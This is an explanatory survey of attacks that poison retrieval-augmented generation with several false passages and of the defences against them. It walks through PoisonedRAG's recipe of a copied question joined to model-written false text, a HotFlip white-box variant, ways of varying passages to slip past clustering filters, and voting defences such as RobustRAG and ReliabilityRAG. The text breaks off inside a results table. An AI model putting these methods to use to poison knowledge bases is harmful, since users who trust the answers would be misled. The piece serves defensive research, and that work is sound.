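# Poisoning retrieval-augmented generation with several passages: attack success against detectability

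## How retrieval-augmented generation can be poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a document collection. Facebook's AI research group introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG's security problems. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which may be out of date or contain little about a specialised subject, and it sometimes produces plausible but false answers. Retrieval gives the model relevant text when someone asks a question.

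This arrangement lets anyone who can add text to the collection influence the answer, because the model may repeat false text that the system retrieves. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker adds to the collection to produce a chosen false answer, called the target answer. Attackers often add several for one question. Passages that repeat one claim in similar words are effective, but a defence can recognise them as a group and remove them. Varying the passages makes them harder to group, but the retriever must still pick up each one, and each must still support the target answer. Since 2024, researchers have developed attacks and defences that address this trade-off.

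### From a question to an answer

The operator of a RAG system begins by cutting documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, the retriever computes an embedding for the question too and compares it with the stored ones. A common yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question with embedding $e_q$ and a passage with embedding $e_p$ it is

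$$\cos(e_q, e_p) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_p}{\lVert e_q \rVert \, \lVert e_p \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Some systems use the dot product (the numerator alone) or the ordinary distance between the two points. For embeddings scaled to length 1, all three measures produce the same ranking, because the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$. Distances of 0.35 and 0.74 then correspond to cosines of about 0.94 and 0.73.

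The retriever returns the K highest-scoring passages, where K is the retrieval depth. Some systems then use a second model to reorder the candidates more carefully. The system puts the question and the K passages in one prompt, and the language model answers using the passages and what it learned in training.

No step in this basic sequence checks whether a passage is true. The score measures how close the passage is in meaning to the question, and a false answer can be as close as the true one.

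### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual threat model comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this kind of attack. The attacker picks a question and a target answer, and can add a few passages to the collection. The attacker cannot change the question, the retriever or the language model. In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker also cannot read the collection or query the language model. The poison budget, B, is the number of poisoned passages the attacker may add for one question.

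To succeed, a poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. Its embedding must be close enough to the question's for the retriever to select it, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. Once in the prompt, it must also lead the model to the target answer, which they call the generation condition. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. For example, a passage that only copied the question would score very well with the retriever but contain nothing to lead the model to the false answer.

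Attackers differ in what they know about the retriever. With white-box access, they can use its gradients, which show how a change of wording would move a passage's embedding, to adjust the text until it scores highly. White-box access is a realistic assumption wherever an operator uses a publicly released retriever; Zou and colleagues point to ChatRTX, an NVIDIA RAG product whose default retriever anyone can download. Black-box attackers lack the retriever's gradients but may be able to use another model's. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, assume an attacker who cannot inspect the real embedding model but computes gradients on a public substitute and relies on the result carrying over to the real one.

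An attacker needs to add very little text relative to the size of the collection. Most experiments use one or more of three public question-answering benchmarks: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, with about 8.8 million from web documents. Jung and colleagues added ten poisoned passages for each of 100 questions, or between 0.011% and 0.037% of the collection, depending on the benchmark. These percentages are a poor measure of the danger because the model receives only the K retrieved passages, and a handful of false ones can be the majority of those.

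How an attacker gets text into a collection depends on where the collection's text comes from. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia, false news pages, websites set up for the purpose, and insiders at a company with a private collection. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes an experiment on the live web. In spring 2026, researchers at Fudan University used ordinary accounts to post articles about an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol" on nine sites that AI search tools already cited often. Within a week, eight of the ten tools they tested had cited the posts. Grok linked to a planted post in 30 of its 32 answers and ChatGPT in 7 of 20, but only 53% of Grok's answers and 10% of ChatGPT's repeated a planted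 detail. The effect was much weaker for a question that people already discuss online, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Of the four tools that search the English-language web, only Perplexity cited the researchers' posts on that question, in about 11% of its answers.

An invented concept is probably an easy case because there are no genuine passages to compete with the planted ones. However, the researchers changed the topic, the competition and the type of question together, so they could not separate the three effects. Planted text can reach live systems, but nearly all the evidence on how several poisoned passages perform against genuine ones, and against defences, comes from laboratory tests.

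### One question, ten passages

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, a paper that proposes a defence, print a case small enough to follow by hand. The question is "What county is Macungie, PA in?" Macungie is a borough in Lehigh County, Pennsylvania. The attacker's target answer is Montgomery County. The system retrieves ten passages:

| Passages | Content |
|---|---|
| 5 poisoned | Each places Macungie in Montgomery County |
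| 4 honest | Two describe the borough and two describe Lower Macungie Township; all name Lehigh County |
| 1 irrelevant | A page of apartment listings |

Here B is 5 and K is 10. If the attacker used only one poisoned passage, the retriever might rank it outside the top ten, and the attack would fail. Even if it were retrieved, the model would see one passage supporting Montgomery County and four supporting Lehigh County. Using five passages makes it more likely that at least one is retrieved. They also take places that clean passages could have filled, and they give the model what looks like agreement among separate sources. Jiao and colleagues list the poisoned passages first. If that is also their retrieval rank, a system with K = 5 would pass only poisoned passages to the model.

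The two numbers are independent, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Divide and Doubt*, because the attacker chooses how much of the budget to use and the operator sets the depth. Zou and colleagues varied each in turn. With K fixed at 5, attacks succeeded more often as B rose to 5 and then levelled off, since no more than five passages can reach the model. With B fixed at 5, success stayed high up to K = 5 and declined beyond it, because the additional passages retrieved were clean.

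Retrieving more passages can be a very weak defense. In a HotpotQA test with three poisoned passages and Llama-2-13B, Jiao and colleagues found that doubling the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 10 lowered the attack's success rate only from 76% to 74%.

The effect of adding poisoned passages also depends on the model. Jiao and colleagues raised the number of poisoned passages from three to five out of ten retrieved, with no defence in place. On MS MARCO, the attack's success rate rose from 72% to 87% against Llama-2-13B, but only from 22% to 23% against GPT-4o. On Natural Questions, the same change raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 22% to 40%. It may take more poisoned passages to mislead a model that can already answer the question without retrieval.

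Using several poisoned passages makes an attack easier to detect. A defence that compares passages with one another has nothing to match a single false passage about Macungie with, but five passages written for the same question and the same county resemble each other. Jiao and colleagues tested 900 attacked questions from three attacks and three benchmarks, and in 896 of them the poisoned passages were closer to one another, on average, than to the clean passages. For black-box PoisonedRAG passages on HotpotQA, the average distance was 0.35 between two poisoned passages, 0.65 between two clean ones and 0.74 between a poisoned and a clean one.

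Some closeness between passages that match the same question is unavoidable. If two passages each have cosine similarity *c* with the question, with *c* positive, their similarity to each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$, or 0.62 for *c* = 0.9. Honest passages that score equally well are under the same constraint, so it does not explain why poisoned ones are so much closer together. The poisoned ones are closer because attackers write them for one question and one answer, often copying the question's wording. An attacker can write them differently to try to increase their dispersion, which is how far apart the poisoned passages for one question lie in embedding space.

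A clustering filter is a defence that groups retrieved passages by similarity and removes a suspiciously tight group. This is difficult because genuine passages can resemble each other too. In the Macungie list, both descriptions of the borough call it the second oldest in the county and a suburb of Allentown. Jiao and colleagues' own filter removed all four genuine passages along with the five false ones.

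Attackers can respond to filters of this kind with adaptive attacks, which are designed with varying degrees of knowledge about the defence. Chen and colleagues designed their attack with clustering defences in mind but without feedback from them, whereas Jiao and colleagues also tested their filter against an attacker who could use the filter's responses to choose among candidate passages.

### Measures of attack and defence

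The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the target answer. Definitions of success vary between papers. Zou and colleagues count a success if the target answer appears anywhere in the response, as do Jiao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also require the correct answer to be absent. Jung and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge the response.

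Suppose the system replies that Macungie is in Lehigh County and not, as some sources claim, in Montgomery County. The first rule counts this as a success for the attacker because the reply contains "Montgomery County". Chen and colleagues' rule counts it as a failure. A competent judge model would presumably do the same, but the result would then depend on the model and its instructions. For the same responses, the stricter rule gives an equal or lower success rate, so a figure of 60% from Chen and colleagues indicates a more complete deception than 60% from Jiao and colleagues.

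Zou and colleagues compared their looser rule with their own reading of the responses, for five language models under both kinds of access. The automatic count was higher in eight of the ten comparisons, by at most eight percentage points. This is reassuring for undefended systems, where the model mostly adopts the false answer, but less so for defended ones, where responses that mention both answers may be more common.

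Zou et al., Chen et al. and Jiao et al. each report main results on 100 questions per benchmark, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points. Differences of two or three points in these experiments therefore mean little. Jung et al. used 1,000 questions per benchmark, which reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points.

An attack can have a low success rate because the defence worked or because the poisoned passages were never retrieved. Poison retrieval recall distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of injected passages that are retrieved before any defence acts. In the Macungie case, all five were retrieved. Recall cannot reach 100% when B exceeds K. For example, with ten injected passages and a retrieval depth of five, it is at most 50%.

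The clean filtering rate is the share of unpoisoned retrieved passages that a defence removes. Papers usually report it alongside accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly. A higher clean filtering rate does not always lower accuracy, since a model can sometimes answer correctly from its training after a filter has removed the evidence.

Two further measures describe the text itself. ROUGE-L scores how far two texts share the same words in the same order, even when other words stand in between, and Chen and colleagues use it to keep poisoned passages from repeating each other's wording. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

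$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_{<n})\right),$$

so a model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would assign the text a perplexity of 20. Fluent prose scores low and garbled strings score high. A defender can flag passages with unusually high perplexity, and an attacker who alters words to move an embedding can discard the replacements that raise it most.

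## PoisonedRAG and passages written independently (2024)

PoisonedRAG grew out of an attack on retrievers alone. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) aimed only to make a passage rank highly for as many users as possible, whatever they asked. Their experiments involved no target answer and no language model to write one.

### Passages optimised only to be retrieved

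Zhong and colleagues start from a set of sample questions, group similar ones, and build one passage for each group. The passage for a group $\mathcal{Q}$ should have the highest possible average similarity to the questions in it:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(a'),$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the parts of the retriever that embed questions and passages. The search begins with an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time. The retriever's gradient gives a cheap estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise the score, and the attacker keeps replacements that do raise it. This technique, called HotFlip, comes from earlier work on fooling text classifiers. The attacker adds more passages in order to cover more kinds of question, rather than to outnumber the honest passages on any one of them.

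An attack on a question counted as a success if at least one such passage appeared among the top 20 results. For Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single passage succeeded on 84.2% of unseen Natural Questions queries, and ten passages on 98.1%. The attack was less effective against retrievers trained on labelled pairs, such as ANCE and DPR, where fifty passages succeeded on 34.3% and 18.8% of queries respectively. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever.

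The passages also worked on collections they had not been built for. On a set of financial documents, the retriever returned at least one of 50 passages for 94.1% of questions. But the passages almost never worked on other retrievers. When Zhong and colleagues moved them between closely related models, success was below 0.5%, and between unrelated models it was zero. BM25, an older method that matches words instead of embeddings, never retrieved them.

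Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original experiments and largely confirmed the results. The main discrepancy was for a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, where one passage reached 48.4% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typing error. They also found that the attack was weaker against more recent retrievers and again transferred poorly to retrievers the attacker had not used.

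Token replacement produces text that no person would write, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that simple defences can exploit this. They also tried fixing a conspiracy claim at the start of each passage and optimising only the rest. Ten such passages still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions with Contriever. A search engine user would see the claim, but a language model would have little reason to use it in an answer because it would be unrelated to the question. When Zou and colleagues ran the original attack against complete RAG systems, the retriever returned at least 97% of the injected passages, yet the systems gave the target answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newer language models and got between 0% and 8%.

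### Two conditions and a passage in two parts

PoisonedRAG, from February 2024, does aim at a target answer, and its formal objective is the attack success rate itself:

$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the unpoisoned collection, $\Gamma$ is the full set of poisoned passages, $\mathcal{E}$ retrieves K passages for question $Q_i$, and $R_i$ is the target answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

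Solving this directly is difficult because an attacker has no gradients for a commercial language model, the optimization would take a lot of computation even with them, and text tuned to one model may fail on another. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the objective with their retrieval and generation conditions, applied to each passage separately. A passage meets the generation condition if a model gives the target answer when that passage is its only context. They reason that a passage that is persuasive alone should also help when it appears among others.

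With this simplification, the attack needs few resources, and the model writes each passage without reference to the others for the same question. Any variety among the passages comes from randomness in the model's output.

Each passage has two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The attacker first has a language model write $I$, a short false text that supports the target answer, and then checks that a model reading only $I$ gives that answer. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 GPT-4 calls per passage, depending on the benchmark. The other part, $S$, brings the passage close to the question.

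In the black-box version, $S$ is simply the question. No text is closer in meaning to a question than the question itself, so the attacker does not need to know which retriever the operator uses. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and adjusts it to maximise the similarity of the whole passage:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \; \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big),$$

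where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ embed the question and the passage. Zou and colleagues use HotFlip for this, so the method of the 2023 attack survives, but it now applies to only part of a passage and to one question. The false text stays readable while the words in front of it become garbled. A method that substitutes synonyms keeps the opening more natural, at a small cost in retrieval on two of the three benchmarks.

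Zou and colleagues also injected each part alone. The table gives the attack success rate, then the poison retrieval recall, in the black-box setting with five passages injected and five retrieved.

| Injected text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3%, 100% | 6%, 100% | 2%, 100% |
| False text only | 69%, 48% | 100%, 99% | 57%, 36% |
| Both parts | 97%, 96% | 99%, 100% | 91%, 89% |

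The copied question matters a great deal on Natural Questions and MS MARCO but not at all on HotpotQA, where the retriever found almost every false text without it. Chen and colleagues saw the same split in 2026, when the false text alone succeeded on 85% to 90% of HotpotQA questions but only 36% to 40% of Natural Questions. HotpotQA questions combine facts from more than one article and tend to name several people or things, which any passage answering them will probably repeat. A defence that only looked for copied questions would therefore miss attacks that use the false text alone.

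### What five passages achieved

The main experiments injected five poisoned passages per question and used Contriever to retrieve five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system without an attack correctly answered 70% of questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO. The black-box attack produced the target answer on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions respectively, and the white-box attack on 97%, 94% and 90%. Across eight language models, including GPT-4, the black-box attack's success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The white-box attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in every case except Llama-2-13B on MS MARCO, where its success rate was 74%.

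The size of the collection made little difference. With a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, several times larger than the benchmark collections, the black-box attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. Extra clean passages protect a question only if they are closer to it than the poisoned ones, and most passages in a large collection are about other topics.

Access to the retriever's gradients raised poison retrieval recall from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS MARCO, without a matching gain in attack success. Zou and colleagues suspect that token replacement slightly damages the meaning of some passages, and that the copied question may itself make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer. The black-box version also worked on all three retrievers they tried, with success rates of 95% to 97% on Natural Questions. Keeping the choice of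 retriever secret therefore gives little protection against this attack, although it would have stopped the 2023 attack almost completely.

An operator who watches overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack. Of 1,000 non-target Natural Questions queries, 0.3% retrieved a poisoned passage from the black-box attack, and none received a different answer because of it. For the white-box attack, the figures were 0.9% and 0.4%.

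More elaborate systems reduced the attack's success rate, but it still succeeded more than half the time. Self-RAG trains the language model to judge when and how to use retrieved text, and CRAG adds a separate component that grades the text's relevance. Black-box success was 73% to 87% against Self-RAG and 74% to 78% against CRAG. Grading passages for relevance helps little when the false ones are highly relevant. An agent that could search the collection repeatedly before answering gave the target answer on 52% to 72% of questions.

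Some of the remaining failures came from poorly written passages rather than resistance in the system. GPT-4 occasionally placed the false claim in an "alternate universe" or mentioned the true answer while contradicting it, and the model under attack then gave the true answer. A more careful attacker could discard such passages.

### When the retrieval depth exceeds the budget

If $r$ is the poison retrieval recall, the poisoned share of the retrieved passages is

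$$\frac{rB}{K}.$$

With B and K both set to five and recall close to 1, nearly all the passages given to the language model are false. The main reported attack success rate of about 90% therefore mostly measures how often a model repeats a claim when all the retrieved passages support it.

To see what happens when some honest passages get through, Zou and colleagues kept the depth at five and varied how many of the five were poisoned. These are the black-box success rates:

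| Poisoned passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack succeeded about half the time when one passage out of five was false, and on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of questions when two were, so the attacker does not need a majority. More false passages still help, but on Natural Questions the second raised the success rate by 28 percentage points and the third by only 8.

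An obvious defence is to retrieve many more passages than the attacker can add, which dilutes the false ones. Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages while limiting the attacker to five, so false passages made up about a tenth of the context. On HotpotQA the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions in the black-box version and 43% in the white-box version. Success rose again when they let the attacker add more passages, and the longer context made every answer take more computation to generate.

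The low share of poisoned passages is somewhat misleading, because an unpoisoned passage may not contain the right answer. Li and colleagues list an average of 1.2 relevant passages per question in Natural Questions and 1.1 in MS MARCO. Those labels are incomplete, but they suggest that many of the passages ranked between 6 and 50 neither support the true answer nor contradict the false one. Five poisoned passages could therefore be most of the passages that give an answer, even if they are a small minority of the context.

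### Paraphrasing, perplexity and duplicate removal

Apart from greater depth, Zou and colleagues tested three defences.

In the first, a language model rewords the user's question before retrieval. The attacker prepared the passages for the original wording, so the new question might no longer match them. Black-box success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Recall fell most on MS MARCO, from 89% to 70%, and did not fall on HotpotQA. Rewording a question preserves its meaning, and an embedding-based retriever is designed to return similar passages for questions with the same meaning.

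The second defence, flagging passages with high perplexity, performed poorly because a threshold low enough to catch most poisoned passages also flagged a large share of clean ones. This is unsurprising for the black-box version, where each passage is a normal question followed by fluent text from GPT-4. The white-box passages were only slightly easier to detect even though they open with garbled text, possibly because the fluent second part lowers the perplexity of the whole passage.

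Zou and colleagues say they calculated perplexity for this test with cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokeniser. A tokeniser splits text into tokens but assigns them no probabilities, so the source of the scores is unclear. The negative result for white-box passages therefore deserves less weight than the others.

The third defence removes exact duplicates by computing a SHA-256 hash of every text in the collection and deleting texts whose hashes match. The hash is a fixed-length code that changes completely if even one character of the text changes. Neither attack success nor recall changed on any benchmark, under either kind of access. GPT-4 had worded each false text differently, so there were no duplicates to remove.

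### Why different wording is not different meaning

The hash test shows that the five passages are not copies of one another. It doesn't measure how similar they are, since even two texts that differ only by a comma produce different codes.

Unlike a hash, an embedding should change very little when a passage is reworded. Developers train a retriever to place a question near the passages that answer it, even when the two share few words, so it must give similar vectors to different wordings of the same idea. Replacing "located in" with "belongs to" should barely move the embedding, though it changes the hash entirely.

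The five poisoned passages about Macungie illustrate this. One calls the borough quaint, another praises its scenery, and two describe its placement in Lehigh County as a common mistake. The wording differs, but all five are short descriptions that place the town in the same wrong county. According to the distances Jiao and colleagues report, each has a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 to another in the group. These similarities are below the 0.98 at which their defence treats two passages as near-duplicates, so even a looser form of duplicate removal left all five in place, and detecting them requires a clustering filter.

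The way PoisonedRAG generates passages makes this similarity between them hard to avoid. One model writes all the passages for a question from the same instructions, and the black-box version also starts each one with a copy of the question. Natural Questions queries average about nine words, and the false texts run to a few dozen, so roughly a fifth of each passage is identical to the others. Asking the model for another paraphrase changes the remaining words but not the subject or the claim. To make the passages less similar, an attacker would have to vary what the passages discuss or how they support the answer.

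### The attack in 2026

Later measurements without a defence disagree considerably, but the original result has held up for small open models. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack, using GPT-5 mini to write the passages, and tested it on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Under the stricter counting rule, and with five passages injected and five retrieved, black-box success was 89% to 91% on HotpotQA and 86% to 92% on Natural Questions. White-box access raised the Natural Questions rates to between 94% and 96%.

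Jiao and colleagues report an attack success rate of only 30% for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, using the black-box passages that Zou and colleagues released. Their looser counting rule cannot explain the lower figure, but retrieval depth also differed. Their system retrieved ten passages, five of them poisoned, whereas Chen and colleagues' system usually retrieved only poisoned passages.

Zou and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both tested Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA with five black-box passages. The model gave the target answer on 98% of questions when five passages were retrieved and on 77% when ten were retrieved. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the extra retrieved passages plausibly account for a drop of about 20 points for that model. The rest of the gap appears to come from the language model. With the same ten passages and counting rule, GPT-4o gave the target answer on 30%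 of questions, compared with 77% for Llama-2-13B.

Poisoned passages can mislead even capable models. In 2024, GPT-4 gave the target answer on 93% of HotpotQA questions when all five retrieved passages could be false. GPT-4o may be better at recognising the true answer when honest passages are also present, or it may rely more on what it learned in training. Testing it on poisoned passages alone would help to separate these explanations, but neither of the 2026 papers did so. There is even less evidence on newer models. Jiao and colleagues included GPT-5, but report results for it only with their filter switched on.

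## Voting across passages (2024 to 2025)

The defences in the original PoisonedRAG tests gave the model all the retrieved passages in one prompt, where a single false passage among five misled it about half the time. In May 2024, three months after the attack appeared, Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). The model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers, so a false passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG works roughly like a vote, and it can fail once there are as many poisoned passages as honest ones that answer the question.

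### Counting keywords

A simple vote on complete answers would fail because "Lehigh County" and "Macungie is in Lehigh County" are the same answer in different words. The main version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The system splits the K retrieved passages into groups. By default, each group is a single passage.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know if the group contains nothing relevant. Let *n* be the number of groups that produce an answer.
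3. The system extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer does not raise its count.
4. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least
$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta),$$
where the operator chooses the fraction $\alpha$ and the whole number $\beta$.
5. The model answers the question again, using only the remaining keywords in alphabetical order.

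For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers, so one poisoned passage cannot introduce a new keyword by itself.

Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is a paragraph, so a second version combines the model's predictions while it writes. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities for each token. A passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, because no probability exceeds 1.

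Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer, but one poisoned passage can corrupt the whole group's answer. If a single group contains all K passages, voting gives no protection.

### What RobustRAG guarantees

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, the model and the question, and can place up to $k'$ passages with any content at any rank among the K retrieved. Poisoned passages that are not retrieved do not count towards $k'$.

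The reasoning is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system can count votes for each option. Adding $k'$ passages pushes out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest ones. Suppose the remaining honest passages give $v_1$ votes to the leading option and $v_2$ to the runner-up. If

$$v_1 - v_2 > k',$$

the attacker cannot change the winner.

In the keyword method, some keywords have enough votes from unpoisoned passages to stay on the list whatever the attacker does, and others would fall short even with $k'$ extra votes. The attacker can decide whether each of the remaining keywords appears, so Xiang and colleagues run the model on every list the attacker could produce and certify a question only if all of them lead to the correct answer.

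The tests used 100 questions per benchmark and ten retrieved passages per question, one of them corrupted. With Mistral-7B, keyword counting answered 61% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack. Its certified accuracy, a lower bound on accuracy against any attack that corrupts one passage, was 26%. On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, the figures were 71% and 38%. Actual attacks did less damage than the bound allows. With one PoisonedRAG passage, the system still answered 64% of Natural Questions correctly, and the attack success rate was 12%, compared with 37% without the defence.

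Xiang and colleagues state that robust answers are possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. An honest passage about apartments in Macungie, for example, isn't useful for a question about its county because it provides no vote on the answer. Natural Questions has so few labelled relevant passages per question that two poisoned ones might outnumber the honest evidence even when ten passages are retrieved. However, Xiang and colleagues retrieved their passages with Google Search, which may return more pages that answer the question.

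The certified share fell as the number of corrupted passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten were corrupted. The default threshold is never higher than three, so an attacker with three poisoned passages can always put a chosen keyword on the list. Raising the threshold makes this harder but also removes more legitimate keywords.

Isolation also requires more computation, and in Xiang and colleagues' tests it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question. It is poorly suited to questions like those in HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several passages. Xiang and colleagues suggested splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this.

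### Choosing the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep. The model then reads those passages in full, so it loses less information than it would with keywords.

The model again answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that produce "I don't know". A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The system represents the results as a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose answers conflict. It then selects the largest set of passages with no line between any of them, known as a maximum independent set:

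$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq V} |S| \quad \text{such that no two passages in } S \text{ conflict.}$$

Finding this set takes exponential time in general, but for 20 passages there are only about a million subsets to check, which takes milliseconds.

In this version, reliability matters only when several sets are equally large, in which case the system prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues give each passage a weight. The system repeatedly draws small samples, choosing passages with more weight more often, and the model answers from each sample. The system then looks for the largest consistent set of answers.

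If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and all the honest passages are relevant, the selected set contains exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. For an imperfect detector, the main theorem requires low error rates and allows at most one-fifth of the passages to be poisoned. The probability that a poisoned passage enters the set then falls exponentially as K grows, so the guarantee is weaker when K is only 10. Shen and colleagues' detector was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% accurate on one designed to be difficult.

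Keeping the full passages preserved more accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages from Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG answered 66.0% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 66.6% for the undefended system and 60.4% for RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues then replaced the top-ranked passage with a prompt injection, which contains instructions to the model rather than false evidence. Accuracy fell to 59.6% with ReliabilityRAG, 57.6% with RobustRAG and 31.2% without a defence.

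Using rank as a sign of reliability makes sense for web search, where companies have spent decades making the top results hard to manipulate, but much less sense when rank depends only on embedding similarity. PoisonedRAG passages contain a copy of the question, so they will often rank near the top and receive more weight.

In their main test with several corrupted passages, Shen and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, corrupted those at the end of the list, and reported reasonable accuracy even when 40% were corrupted. Under their default weights, each passage has 90% of the weight of the one above it, so the 20 corrupted passages held less than 4% of the total weight, while the first five passages held 41%. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker whose passages rank first.

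### Five votes against four

In the Macungie example, the system retrieved five passages supporting Montgomery County, four supporting Lehigh County and one irrelevant page. Suppose the model gives the answer each passage supports. The table compares this case with one in which the system retrieves only two poisoned passages and irrelevant pages take the other places.

| Relevant passages | Plain vote | RobustRAG keywords, default settings | Passages kept by ReliabilityRAG |
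|---|---|---|---|
| 5 poisoned, 4 honest | Montgomery | Both counties | The 5 poisoned |
| 2 poisoned, 4 honest | Lehigh | Both counties | The 4 honest |

A plain vote gives the false answer in the first case and the true one in the second. The similarity of the poisoned passages makes no difference, because five near-copies count as five votes, just as five very different texts would.

RobustRAG's keyword count is less strict than a majority vote. The threshold is 1.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so in both a county needs only two votes to stay on the list. This works well against a claim that only one of many passages makes. When two counties stay on the list, the model has to choose between them without knowing how many passages supported each.

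ReliabilityRAG follows the majority more closely, which can help the attacker. With five poisoned passages, it removes all four honest ones, so the model receives only false evidence, whereas without the defence it would have received both answers. A four-to-four tie would have the same result if the poisoned passages ranked higher, even though they were only four of the ten retrieved.

Jiao and colleagues measured how much the number of poisoned passages affects attack success. They gave each defence ten retrieved passages and raised the number of black-box PoisonedRAG passages among them from three to five. Each entry below gives the attack success rate before and after the increase.

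| Model and benchmark | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% → 77% | 33% → 62% | 18% → 48% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 68% → 80% | 30% → 76% | 14% → 30% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS MARCO | 72% → 87% | 20% → 72% | 12% → 42% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% → 30% | 30% → 33% | 16% → 46% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 22% → 40% | 24% → 30% | 14% → 37% |
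| GPT-4o, MS MARCO | 22% → 23% | 27% → 37% | 20% → 40% |

For Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both greatly reduced the attack's success when three passages were poisoned. With five, RobustRAG lost most of its benefit on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, while ReliabilityRAG still helped, but much less.

GPT-4o was already fairly resistant, and RobustRAG helped it little. With five poisoned passages, ReliabilityRAG raised the attack's success rate above the rate with no defence, by 16 points on HotpotQA and 17 on MS MARCO. This would be expected if the filter sometimes removes the unpoisoned passages when they are in the minority, as in the Macungie example, but Jiao and colleagues do not report which passages it kept.

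### Variety does not add votes

If these defences depend on the number of poisoned passages, making the passages less alike should not help an attacker much. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their September 2026 paper. They compared PoisonedRAG with a set of passages that varied in style and in how they supported the target answer. On HotpotQA, black-box passages for the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 in the diverse set and 0.90 in PoisonedRAG.

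| Target model | RobustRAG: PoisonedRAG | RobustRAG: diverse | ReliabilityRAG: PoisonedRAG | ReliabilityRAG: diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
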